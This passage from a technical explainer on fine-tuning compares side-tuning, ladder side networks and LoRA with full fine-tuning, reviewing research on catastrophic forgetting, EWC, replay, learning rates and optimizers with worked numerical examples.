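| 0.9 | (1.8, 1.4) | First |
| 0.8 | (1.6, 1.8) | Second |
| 0.5 | (1, 3) | Second |
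| 0 | (0, 5) | Second |

At α = 0.8, the base has four times the side network's weight in the average, but the combined output still matches the side network's choice. The threshold also depends on the input. If the side network gives (0, 2) for another input on which the base again gives (2, 1), the choice flips at α = 2/3. A single α can therefore preserve the original model's answer to one question and change its answer to another.

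It would be natural to read α as the original's share of the work, but the side network can compensate for any value below 1. To obtain a desired output T, it needs to produce

S(x) = (T − αB(x)) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.9 and T = (0, 5), this gives S(x) = (−18, 41). The side network cancels the base's contribution, so the blend is 0.9 × (2, 1) + 0.1 × (−18, 41) = (0, 5), the same output as when α is 0.

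The combined model can also behave exactly like the original without using the original's frozen weights. If S is an exact copy of B, then R(x) = B(x) for every α, including α = 0, where B contributes nothing to the output. This holds at the start of training if the side network is initialized as a copy of B.

Zhang and colleagues found that the learned α tended to be higher when the base model's original task was relevant to the new one, and they called for a more rigorous study of the relationship. So in practice α may be a useful clue to how much the original model contributes, but the examples above show that it isn't proof.

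### Ladder side-tuning

Sung, Cho and Bansal (2022) designed the side network in *LST* to save memory during training. Training with adapters or LoRA requires storing the intermediate results of many frozen layers for backpropagation. A side network that only reads from the backbone avoids this, because changing the side network doesn't affect the backbone's activations.

The side network is a narrow transformer. With a reduction factor of 8, a backbone with vectors of 768 numbers gets a side network with vectors of 96. Trained matrices shrink the backbone's activations to this size, and the input to layer i of the side network is

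μ_i h_i^f + (1 − μ_i) h_{i−1}^g

where h_i^f is the shrunken activation from the backbone, h_{i−1}^g is the output of the previous side layer, and μ_i is a trained gate between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5. After the last side layer, another trained matrix expands the vector to full size. The side network then makes the prediction, though it does so through the backbone's own frozen output matrix. It also reuses the backbone's frozen word embeddings.

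Ladder side-tuning preserves the original model's weights and, for a given text, all its activations, but replaces its output. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to PEFT methods, describes the original model here as a feature extractor. During a long reply, the original model also processes words that the side network generated.

The gates have a limiting case similar to α = 0. If training drove every μ_i to zero, the side network would receive nothing from the backbone's layers and become a small separate model that used the large one's vocabulary. Even then, it might retain something of the original, because Sung and colleagues initialize it from a pruned copy of the backbone, keeping the rows of each weight matrix that they estimate to be most important.

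On T5-base, ladder side-tuning cut training memory by 69% compared with full fine-tuning, while adapters and LoRA cut it by 26%. Its average GLUE score was 84.1, compared with 85.3 for LoRA. The memory saved can be used to train with a larger backbone. T5-large with ladder side-tuning scored 87.1 and needed 12.2 gigabytes, slightly less than T5-base with LoRA. *Low-rank Attention Side-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) criticizes the ladder design because it trains relatively many parameters and is less accurate than the best methods without a side network.

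Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Quantized Side Tuning*, found another weakness. Ladder-tuned models repeated themselves when generating long texts. The team attributes this to the starting point, since a system that predicts from the side network alone begins training far from the pretrained model. They therefore returned to side-tuning's blend and combined the final vectors as

h = αh_f + (1 − α)h_g

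before the output matrix, with α starting at 1. The combined model then begins with exactly the backbone's output, and training can move it away. The backbone in this method is a version of the original compressed to 4 bits per weight, so what stays frozen is already an approximation.

They used the method to turn Llama 2 70B into a chatbot, and had GPT-4 grade its answers out of 10. It scored 7.07, compared with 6.86 for the original and 6.61 for a version trained with QLoRA, which is LoRA on a 4-bit backbone. In mathematics, however, the original did better than both. The combined model fell behind in that subject even though its backbone was frozen and its output began as the backbone's own.

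### Ladders on current language models

*Ladder Up, Memory Down* (Zheng, Cerisara and colleagues, December 2025) tested ladders on newer models, mainly from Alibaba's Qwen family. The ladder needed about half of QLoRA's peak memory. A seven-billion-parameter model with 2,000-token texts fitted on a 12-gigabyte consumer graphics card, where QLoRA ran out of memory. These figures assume standard attention, and other memory-saving techniques could alter the comparison.

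The team trained both methods on 1,000 worked solutions and tested them on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the ladder solved 68.9% and QLoRA 70.4%, a difference within the variation between runs. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics, the ladder solved 67.2% and QLoRA 70.4%. The ladder was weaker at judging whether sentences are grammatical, scoring 0.61 to QLoRA's 0.69 with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

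They also asked whether ladders benefit as much from additional computation. They fitted the test loss to the curve

L(C) = b/C^λ + E

where C is the amount of training computation, E is the loss that more training cannot remove, and λ governs how quickly the rest shrinks. For the seven-billion-parameter model, λ was 0.26 with the ladder and 0.27 with QLoRA. The team concludes that the two scale equally well. The 95% interval for the ladder runs from 0.10 to 0.48, though, so the data are also compatible with a substantial difference.

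Zheng and colleagues also simplified the design by connecting the ladder to only some of the backbone's layers, starting the side network from random weights, and adding its final output to the backbone's. In one version, they left some side layers unconnected to the backbone, which makes the whole system deeper. With the same number of trained parameters, this version solved 68.4% of MATH-500, compared with 67.3% for an ordinary ladder, and used fewer tokens of written reasoning. The side network can thus do its own further processing after reading from the original model.

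### How much of the work the frozen part does

Whether the whole system counts as an adapted version of the original model depends on how much the frozen network contributes. This is better tested by removing or disturbing one part and measuring what the system loses than by looking at the stored weights or α. The stored weights are not enough to determine the contribution, since they are intact even at α = 0, and neither is the value of α.

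Rusu and colleagues did this with noise. They added random numbers to the activations of one column at one layer and increased the amount until the game score fell by half. The less noise this takes, the more the system depends on that column. If noise with variance σ² halves the score, the column's sensitivity is 1/σ², and its share is

share of column k = (1/σ_k²) / Σ_j (1/σ_j²)

Suppose the threshold noise variance is 0.1 in the frozen column and 0.4 in the new column. The sensitivities are the reciprocals, 10 and 2.5, so the frozen column's share at that layer is 10/12.5, or 80%.

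The shares differed from layer to layer. Rusu and colleagues used a faster approximation of this measure for most of their analysis. When the new game was Pong flipped left to right, the system reused the old column's visual layers but largely relearned the later layer that controls movement. Across the Atari games, results were best when the system mixed old and new visual features and worst when it relied completely on the old ones, so a large share for the original is not a sign of successful adaptation.

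A frozen network can also help just by adding units, regardless of what it learned before. Rusu and colleagues tested this by connecting the new column to a frozen network with random weights. On the Pong variants, the new column scored 134 with the random network, 209 with a trained one and 100 with neither. Nearly a third of the improvement therefore required no earlier learning. A fair test of the original's contribution should compare it with both a random network of the same shape and no network at all.

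For side-tuning, Zhang and colleagues compared the base alone, the side network alone and the two together on iTaskonomy. The average ranks were 2.55, 2.10 and 1.36, where 1 is best. Adding the base improved the side networks' average rank, but even alone these small networks ranked better than the base. Ranks do not measure the size of these differences.

Ladder side networks appear to rely more on the backbone. Sung and colleagues found that a side network did clearly worse than the full ladder when it was trained without the backbone or connected to it only at the end. The mathematics results from Zheng and colleagues support this indirectly. Their side network started from random weights and was trained on 1,000 worked solutions, far too few to learn both language and competition mathematics, so most of the ability behind its 67% or 69% score must have come from the backbone.

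These experiments suggest that a system counts as an adapted version of the original model only if replacing the original with a random network would make a difference. Otherwise, that description is true only of the files on disk, or of the side network's ancestry if it began as a copy of the original. When the original does make a difference, the experiments don't supply a percentage at which the system becomes a new model. The answer depends on why someone wants to know, which the later discussion of identity criteria covers.

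A large contribution from the backbone also doesn't mean that the original model's behavior is preserved, because a ladder could depend on the backbone for every answer and still answer every question differently than the original model would.

### A side network that disappears after training

Side networks save memory in training, but running two networks takes time. Sung and colleagues had suggested that the two could run in parallel. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Memory-Efficient Transfer Learning with Fading Side Networks via Masked Dual Path Distillation* (April 2026) that they can do so only partly, because each side layer has to wait for activations from the backbone. They use the side network for training and then discard it.

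During training, the side network's layers learn to reproduce the backbone's activations, and a new output layer on the backbone learns to reproduce the side network's predictions. After training, the backbone makes predictions without the side network. The table gives results for T5-base on GLUE, using the better of the method's two versions.

| Method | Training memory (GB) | Average score | Running time (ms) |
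|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 17.6 | 85.2 | 232.5 |
| LoRA | 12.6 | 85.3 | 238.1 |
| Ladder side-tuning | 5.5 | 84.1 | 462.7 |
| Fading side network | 3.4 | 84.8 | 234.8 |

They also tested one trained system at matching photographs to captions, with and without its side network. Removing the side network raised the speed from 7.98 to 14.71 queries per second and lowered the combined retrieval score only from 541.9 to 541.2.

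The removal test suggests that the backbone accounts for nearly all of the performance, but it is no longer the original backbone. Training also fitted the new output layer and changed the scaling and shifting values in the normalization step of every block. Most of the original weights are untouched, but the changed normalization values can alter activations throughout the network, so the method falls outside PEFT in the narrower sense.

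With the earlier side networks, removing the addition and reading the backbone's own output recovers the original model. Here, removing the side network leaves the adapted model. As with Houlsby's adapters, recovering the original model, or measuring how much it contributes, also requires restoring the old normalization values and output layer.

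## What full fine-tuning makes a model forget

Full fine-tuning overwrites the original weights, so the original model survives only to the extent that the fine-tuned model can still do what the original did. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen gave an early account of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or knowledge through new training. They described it in the small networks of the time and called it "catastrophic interference". Freezing the weights is supposed to prevent this loss, but it cannot rule out some kinds of it.

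### Measuring what is lost

The simplest way to measure forgetting is to compare accuracy on an old task before and after new training. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model for images and text on five tasks in a row. With full supervised fine-tuning, the model averaged 62.8% when tested on each task right after learning it, but 40.3% when tested on all five at the end.

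A measure of this kind covers only the tasks someone thought to test. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, used the rise in pretraining loss instead. They fully fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on twelve kinds of text and fitted the pretraining loss afterwards to

L_after = L_before + A D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

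Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the new data, and p is the share of old pretraining text mixed into the training. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of new data and shrinks with the size of the model. Mixing in old text has the same effect as making the model 1 + Bp times larger. For scientific papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74, so 1% of old text has the effect of a model 6.4 times larger, which divides the middle term by about four. In the smallest model, trained on 30 million tokens of papers, that term falls from roughly 0.6 to under 0.2.

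Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tracked individual facts, which an average loss doesn't show. The facts were the identifiers that the Gene Ontology, a catalog of gene functions, assigns to its terms. Llama 3.1 8B initially got 43 of the 800 sampled identifiers right. They trained it on 400 of the terms for 20 passes and tested it after each pass. The model got 24 of those 43 identifiers wrong at least once. Among the 43, identifiers in the training set went wrong at about a tenth the rate of those left out. This count is strict because one wrong answer marks a fact as degraded even if the model later gets it right again. The test also looked only at the model's most probable answer, which a small shift in probabilities can change.

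Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used LoRA, so the combined model went wrong on these facts while the original weights stayed frozen.

### Why some weight changes cost more than others

How much a model forgets depends on which way its weights move as well as how far. Let L be the pretraining loss, θ the original weights and Δθ the change that fine-tuning makes. For a small change,

L(θ + Δθ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L·Δθ + ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ

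where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. At a minimum of the loss the gradient ∇L is zero, so only the last term remains:

rise in loss ≈ ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ

In a network with two weights, the loss might have curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second. Moving the first weight by 0.1 would then raise the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, while moving the second by the same amount would raise it by only ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005. The second weight would have to move by 1 to raise the loss by 0.5.

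The formula assumes that pretraining ended at a minimum, which may not be true. Luo and colleagues avoid this assumption by instead expanding the drift of the model's output probabilities on old data. Drift is zero at the old weights and never negative, so the old weights minimize it. Its curvature there is the Fisher information matrix F, which developers can estimate by averaging the products of the gradients of the model's log-probabilities. Both versions hold only for small changes to the weights, and full fine-tuning doesn't limit how far the weights move.

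Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method that side-tuning was compared with, penalizes changes to a weight in proportion to its importance to the old task. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced EWC and takes the importance F_i of each weight from the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. Suppose one weight has F = 100 and another has F = 1, and the new task's loss for each is ½(δ − 1)², where δ is the distance moved. The new task alone would move each weight by 1. With a penalty of ½F_iδ², the total loss is lowest at δ = 1/(1 + F_i), so the first weight moves by about 0.01 and the second by 0.5.

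EWC leaves out the rest of F, because the full matrix for an eight-billion-parameter model would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Estimating the diagonal is cheap by comparison. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that 200 samples were enough for its image classifiers. But the diagonal leaves out how weights act together. Let

H = [[50.5, −49.5], [−49.5, 50.5]]

Here the two curvatures are still 100 and 1, but they lie along combinations of the weights. Raising both weights by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount raises it by 1. The diagonal approximation predicts an increase of 0.505 for each, so it penalizes the nearly harmless change too heavily and the harmful one too lightly. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) tries to improve on this with a different approximation to the full matrix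 that also takes little compute.

Luo and colleagues tested how much it matters which weights are protected. They penalized further movement in the weights that had moved most while the model learned earlier tasks, using past movement as a stand-in for high F. The model's final average over the five tasks was 67.3%, compared with 56.2% when they protected a random set of the same size and 55.9% with no protection. This supports the idea that movement in a minority of directions causes most of the forgetting. However, their penalty was proportional to the distance moved. A squared penalty on the same weights, which is closer to EWC's, reached only 57.4%.

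### Replaying old data

Replay mixes old examples into the new training. It adds the old loss itself to the objective, so it doesn't need to approximate that loss and still works when the weights move far from their original values. The 1% of pretraining text in Bethune and colleagues' experiments is replay, and it barely reduced performance on the new data.

Most companies don't release their pretraining data, but a language model can generate a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, define forgetting as any change in the model's outputs on old data, and they penalize that change on text the model generated before fine-tuning. They prompted an instruction-tuned Llama model with a billion parameters using only the marker that opens a document, and it produced passages resembling medical abstracts, fairy tales and computer code. They then trained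 it to write Verilog, a language for designing chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on science and general knowledge, and the penalty prevented almost all of that decline. The penalty worked equally well on text from another model's pretraining data. Training on that borrowed text without the penalty caused more forgetting than fine-tuning on Verilog alone, perhaps because the model then had a second unfamiliar body of text to learn.

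Replay cannot prevent forgetting in a model with no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained a six-million-parameter network on English and Spanish, then fine-tuned it on Spanish. After pretraining on 20 tokens per parameter, the network could improve in Spanish without getting worse in English. After 17,000 tokens per parameter, any improvement in Spanish made its English worse, however strong the penalty.

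### Erased, or no longer reached

When a model stops giving an answer, it may have lost the information, or the information may still be in its weights but no longer reach the output. A test score alone doesn't distinguish the two. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) notes that the distinction is older than language models. Psychologists separated stored from accessible memories in the 1960s, and some early neural networks recovered forgotten associations when they trained on unrelated ones.

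Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied small transformers with known abilities. In one experiment, a network learned in pretraining to count letters in a string, almost always the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b on strings that always contained exactly one more b than a, so the network could keep counting a and add one. Its accuracy on the original task collapsed, but when they removed between 5 and 15 neurons, the old ability came back and the new one got worse. A linear readout from the intermediate activations could also still recover the number of a's. They called the small learned addition a "wrapper" around an otherwise intact ability.

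Jain and colleagues also retrained the fine-tuned networks on the original task. They write that the original ability revived after "only a few gradient steps", but in the counting experiments this took between about 100 and 3,000 steps. A comparison network that had never specialized in counting the letter a needed 4,500, so the head start was modest in the slowest cases.

A test on models that write children's stories gave clearer results. After one form of training against plot twists, 12% of a model's stories still had one, the same share as for a model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After thirty steps of training to write twists, the share rose to 56% for the first model and 31% for the second, which caught up by 3,000 steps. These models were small and mostly fine-tuned with low learning rates. At a higher rate, the linear readout sometimes recovered less of the old ability.

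Retraining is an imperfect test of what a model has forgotten, because it may teach the model the lost knowledge again. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by retraining on some facts and testing on others. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Studying one invented person's birthday gives no information about another's, so any correct answers had to come from knowledge the model had kept. Accuracy after retraining was nearly 100% for the model taken 150 steps into the new training, and 96% for the model taken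 at the end. They argue that the model had lost the ability to apply its knowledge to the task, and they call this spurious forgetting.

Freezing the bottom layers during the new training raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, while the other methods tested reached at most 22%. Even with freezing, the model got more than half of the questions wrong, although it still held nearly all the facts.

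Palit and colleagues found how such a collapse can happen. They also used invented biographies, split into sets A and B. For each kind of question, the answers in A came from one half of a list and those in B from the other half. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. This new training included no facts from A, so the model must have kept the recovered facts through the collapse.

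For example, the model might score Boston 5, Denver 3 and Miami 2 for someone in set A, where Miami belongs to B's half of the cities. Training on the new people raises the score of every city in B's half by 4, for everyone. Miami now scores 6 and becomes the model's answer, but Boston is still ahead of Denver. Subtracting the 4 makes Boston the answer again. In the trained model, subtracting the average shift from the scores removed the collapse entirely and left only the slow decline, which came from changes specific to each fact.

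The shift reverses by itself because normalization fixes the length of the activation vector. When the shared shift is large, the part that distinguishes one person from another must be small. Once answering correctly about the new people depends on that part, training shrinks the shift.

To find out whether this happens in a real language model, Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an openly released model, on new facts and tracked old facts that it had answered correctly. They then subtracted the largest rank-one component from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost facts but also lowered recall of the new ones. Subtracting a random rank-one matrix of the same size did nothing. Without the edit, old facts returned when the new facts were about invented people with arbitrary attributes, but never when they were about real products, whose type gives a clue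 to the manufacturer. The study tested only one pretrained model. It also used new facts whose answers didn't overlap with the old ones, so ordinary training data may produce a weaker effect.

In PEFT, freezing the original weights keeps stored knowledge from being erased, but the added parameters can still stop it from reaching the output. The change that hid most of the old facts in OLMo was a single rank-one matrix added to each weight matrix, and LoRA at rank one can make the same kind of change. The gene-ontology results show that a LoRA model can stop giving answers that its frozen weights still support.

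### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

The training data also affect how much a model forgets. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods by training dozens of versions of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, with different settings, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

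They looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model's answers π₀ to the new model's answers π, averaged over questions from the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y) ln( π₀(y) / π(y) )

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. In this invented example, a question has one wrong answer and two right ones:

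| Answer | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| B (right) | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| C (right) | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| KL from original | 0 | 1.27 | 2.01 |

Both trained models are right 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model already gives, so here it raises the probabilities of the two correct answers, B and C, in proportion. The answers supplied for supervised training all happen to be C, so that training also lowers the probability of B and moves the model further from the original.

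A curve based on this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96) in a small image-classification experiment, and 71% for the language models. Measures based on the weights did worse. Even the size of the weight change weighted by Fisher information, which EWC penalizes, accounted for only 58% in the small experiment. Curvature is therefore an incomplete guide to forgetting once training has changed the weights substantially.

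When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the small network supervised labels chosen to minimize the divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so low forgetting did not require reinforcement learning. The difference in forgetting also did not come from how much of the network changed. Earlier work had suggested that reinforcement learning updates fewer weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to 16-bit rounding, which discarded small updates. In 32 bits, the updates were no longer sparse and performance stayed the same.

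Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar result independently. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on an arithmetic game and tested it on other tasks, including mathematics and safety. Supervised training raised its score on the game by 25.5 points and lowered its other scores by 36.4 on average. Reinforcement learning raised the game score by 60.4 points and left the others roughly unchanged. Many reinforcement learning methods include a penalty for drifting from the original model, but in most cases removing it made little difference. The difference came from training the model on its own current answers. Supervised training on answers collected once, from the original model, still caused severe forgetting, while collecting fresh answers before each pass through the data prevented most of it. In their experiments, divergence on the new task did not always track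 forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes that it does in order to derive how much a model forgets when it learns from a mismatched teacher, so its result does not independently support that assumption.

Luo and colleagues dispute the idea that reinforcement learning naturally resists forgetting. They argue that earlier comparisons used old or narrow tasks that may have appeared in pretraining, so they chose five recent ones. After training on these in sequence, their Qwen model's average on eleven outside tests fell from 59.5 to 53.1 with a standard reinforcement learning method and to 44.9 with supervised training. The loss from reinforcement learning was substantial, though less than half that from supervised training.

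They also argue that drift should be measured on the old tasks. They prove that the average reward on an old task cannot change by more than

R √(TK/2)

where K is the average drift per token on that task, T is the maximum length of an answer and R is the range of possible rewards. The bound is loose, since with answers of up to 1,000 tokens it rules nothing out unless K is below 0.002. But no such guarantee follows from drift on the new task, because a model can answer new questions much as before and old ones very differently. Shenfeld and colleagues chose the new task for a practical reason, which is that nobody can list everything a large model could do before. Text sampled from the original model, as in Marek and colleagues' replay experiments, offers a way to estimate drift on old material without such a list.

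## Whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning

LoRA has a reputation for damaging a model less than full fine-tuning does. This refers to the base model combined with its adapter, not to the stored base model file. All the LoRA scores below are for models running with their adapters active.

### The 2024 comparison

LoRA's reputation for forgetting less comes in large part from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024). The team adapted Llama 2 7B to programming and to mathematics. For each subject, they tried instruction fine-tuning on sets of 100,000 or more questions with answers, and continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of Python files or mathematical web pages.

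"LoRA Learns and Forgets Less" measures learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. It measures forgetting by the model's average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. A drop in this average means the model has lost abilities it had before.

| Training | New skill, full fine-tuning | New skill, best LoRA | Old abilities, full fine-tuning | Old abilities, LoRA |
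|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% (rank 256) |
| Code, instructions | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% (rank 256) |
| Mathematics, instructions | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% (rank 256) |

The new-skill columns give each method's peak score, but the old-ability scores often come from a different point in training, so a row does not describe a single pair of models. LoRA clearly learned less than full fine-tuning in continued pretraining. It forgot seven to nine points less when trained on code, but the difference was under one point when trained on mathematics at rank 256.

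Biderman and colleagues note that a model that changes less will usually forget less, and they tested whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning for the same amount learned. For code, it seemed to. With instruction data, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and kept more of the model's old abilities. For mathematics, full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. The paper's title, "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less", became the common view, mostly without the exception for mathematics.

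The team tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning, choosing the one that worked best on the new task. LoRA's best rate was about ten times higher.

### Equal accuracy

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less. The team used both methods to fine-tune RoBERTa, a text-classification model closely related to BERT, on six tasks where the methods reached the same accuracy. They then measured the model's loss on a sample of its pretraining text. LoRA still forgot less, which suggests that learning less doesn't fully explain its advantage.

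But the result depended on the settings. When they trained rank-8 adapters at several learning rates on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the adapters trained at high rates forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model. Holding α, the constant that scales the update, at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank also increased forgetting, while accuracy on the new task stayed about the same.

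Comparing the two methods at matched accuracy also doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the learning rate. Full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate might have reached the same accuracy and forgotten less.

### Several tasks in a row

Studies of sequential training seem to contradict each other. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks one after another and found that the model lost its earlier abilities faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, with the lowest ranks doing worst. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports that BERT, trained on four tasks in sequence, had average forgetting of 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA.

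In the first experiment, the team merged the adapter into the weights after each task and started a new one. Unlike in the usual setup, the original weights therefore stayed frozen only during the first task.

Pandey measured forgetting as the drop in a task's score between the end of training on that task and the end of the sequence, so a model that learns little has little to lose. Full fine-tuning forgot far more than LoRA by this measure, but its final average over the four tasks was still higher, at 64.5% compared with 59.5%.

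The scores just after training can be worked out from these figures. Average forgetting covers the first three tasks, since the last has no later training to damage it. Adding the losses back gives

full fine-tuning: 64.5 + (3 × 19.9)/4 ≈ 79.4%

LoRA: 59.5 + (3 × 0.6)/4 ≈ 60.0%

Always guessing the more common answer also scores about 60% on average on the standard validation sets of these four tests, so the LoRA models may have learned almost nothing to forget. The learning rate was probably too low for LoRA. Pandey reports a single rate, 0.00002, for both methods, while in the experiments on Llama 2, LoRA needed a rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

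Pandey also froze different parts of BERT. Training only the top layer, with 93% of the parameters frozen, gave 13.2% forgetting. Freezing all twelve layers and training only what sits on top of them gave 3.1%, close to the 2.6% for LoRA in the same experiments. Pandey takes this as evidence that the protection comes from freezing nearly all the parameters, whatever form the trained part has. That is plausible, but setups with so few trainable parameters may forget less because they learn less, and the forgetting scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

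Final accuracy deserves more attention than the drop in accuracy. In Pandey's runs, forgetting was 15.5% with EWC, which penalizes changes to important weights. That was many times as much as with LoRA, but EWC's final accuracy was 67.0%, higher than that of both LoRA and ordinary full fine-tuning. Average forgetting can also hide a large loss on one task. When Pandey extended LoRA's sequence to six tasks, average forgetting was only 5.6%, but accuracy at recognizing paraphrases fell by about 36 points.

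### What the learning rate does

The learning rate strongly affects forgetting even in full fine-tuning. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fully fine-tuned four openly released models with about a billion parameters each to behave as assistants. Among runs with the same loss on the new data, the models trained at higher learning rates had lost more of their general abilities.

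Their explanation is that large steps are wasteful. Doubling a step roughly doubles how far the model's activations move, but it less than doubles the improvement in the loss, because the loss curves upward along the step. For example, suppose a step of size a moves the activations by a and lowers the loss by a − a². To lower the loss by 0.72, a model could take

8 steps of 0.1, which move the activations by 0.8 in total

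3 steps of 0.4, which move the activations by 1.2 in total

Both runs end at the same loss, and the second has moved the activations half as far again.

Whether a step is too large depends on the pretrained model, because the same step does more damage where the model's loss curves more sharply. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints saved at different stages of pretraining and found that later ones usually forgot more. In SmolLM3, an open three-billion-parameter model, forgetting jumped and estimated curvature rose at the point where its developers had begun to lower the pretraining learning rate. Rofin and colleagues describe this link as correlational. If it holds, two studies could disagree about a fine-tuning method just because their base models finished pretraining differently.

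Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, reached a similar practical conclusion for models specialized in a particular field. A smaller learning rate greatly reduced the loss of general ability, while performance in the new field remained comparable. They also tested several other remedies, including LoRA. Their own method, which changes how much each token counts in the training loss, balanced old and new abilities better than LoRA did. None of the remedies removed the trade-off entirely.

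None of this directly compares LoRA at its best with full fine-tuning at its best. In full fine-tuning, the learning rate sets the size of the updates to W, while in LoRA it sets the size of the updates to B and A, whose product is then scaled. Giving both methods the same rate, as Pandey did, is therefore no fairer than giving each the rate that works best for the new task.

### Comparing every learning rate at once

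In *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (May 2026), Liu, Wang and Zhang trained each method at several learning rates instead of choosing one. They saved checkpoints during training and plotted them all, with retained general ability on one axis and the newly learned skill on the other.

One checkpoint beats another outright if it is better on one axis and at least as good on the other. The checkpoints that nothing beats form the Pareto frontier, which marks the best available compromises. An invented example with four checkpoints shows how the choice of learning rate can reverse a conclusion:

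| Checkpoint | General ability | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, high rate | 56 | 66 |
| Full fine-tuning, low rate | 62 | 63 |
| LoRA, high rate | 59 | 62 |
| LoRA, low rate | 61 | 57 |

The full fine-tuning run at the low rate, at (62, 63), beats both LoRA runs on both measures, so only the two full fine-tuning runs are on the frontier. A researcher who keeps only each method's best run for mathematics would miss this. They would compare full fine-tuning at (56, 66) with LoRA at (59, 62) and report that LoRA learns less and forgets less.

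Liu and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They pretrained a small GPT-2 model and fine-tuned it on mathematics, then repeated the comparison on Llama 2 7B with MetaMathQA, the mathematics questions that Biderman's team had used. For every LoRA checkpoint, some full fine-tuning checkpoint had forgotten less and learned at least as much. On Llama, they tried four learning rates for full fine-tuning and four for each of the three LoRA ranks, so full fine-tuning's advantage did not come from trying more learning rates.

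They then used the same Llama runs to reproduce the 2024 result. When they compared each method at the learning rate that gave its best mathematics score, LoRA again learned less and forgot less. But at some smaller learning rates, full fine-tuning learned more and forgot less than LoRA. Lowering the learning rate of full fine-tuning can therefore also reduce forgetting, with a smaller loss of the new skill than using LoRA.

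A frontier shows what is possible, though, and finding it takes many runs, with forgetting measured for each. Someone who chooses settings only by performance on the new task, or who can do only one run, may still preserve more of the original model by using LoRA. Many users also lack the memory for full fine-tuning.

### The optimizer

The full fine-tuning runs on the frontier also used the same optimizer as pretraining. Most language models are pretrained with AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight separately, but some developers now use Muon, which updates each weight matrix as a whole. Liu and colleagues pretrained one GPT-2 model with each optimizer, then fine-tuned both models with both. Fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting on mathematics, instructions and code. Plain gradient descent could teach the models the new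 tasks reasonably well but caused much more forgetting.

They suggest a reason. If fine-tuning adds ΔW to a weight matrix, the harm to old abilities is roughly proportional to

½ E‖ΔW x‖²

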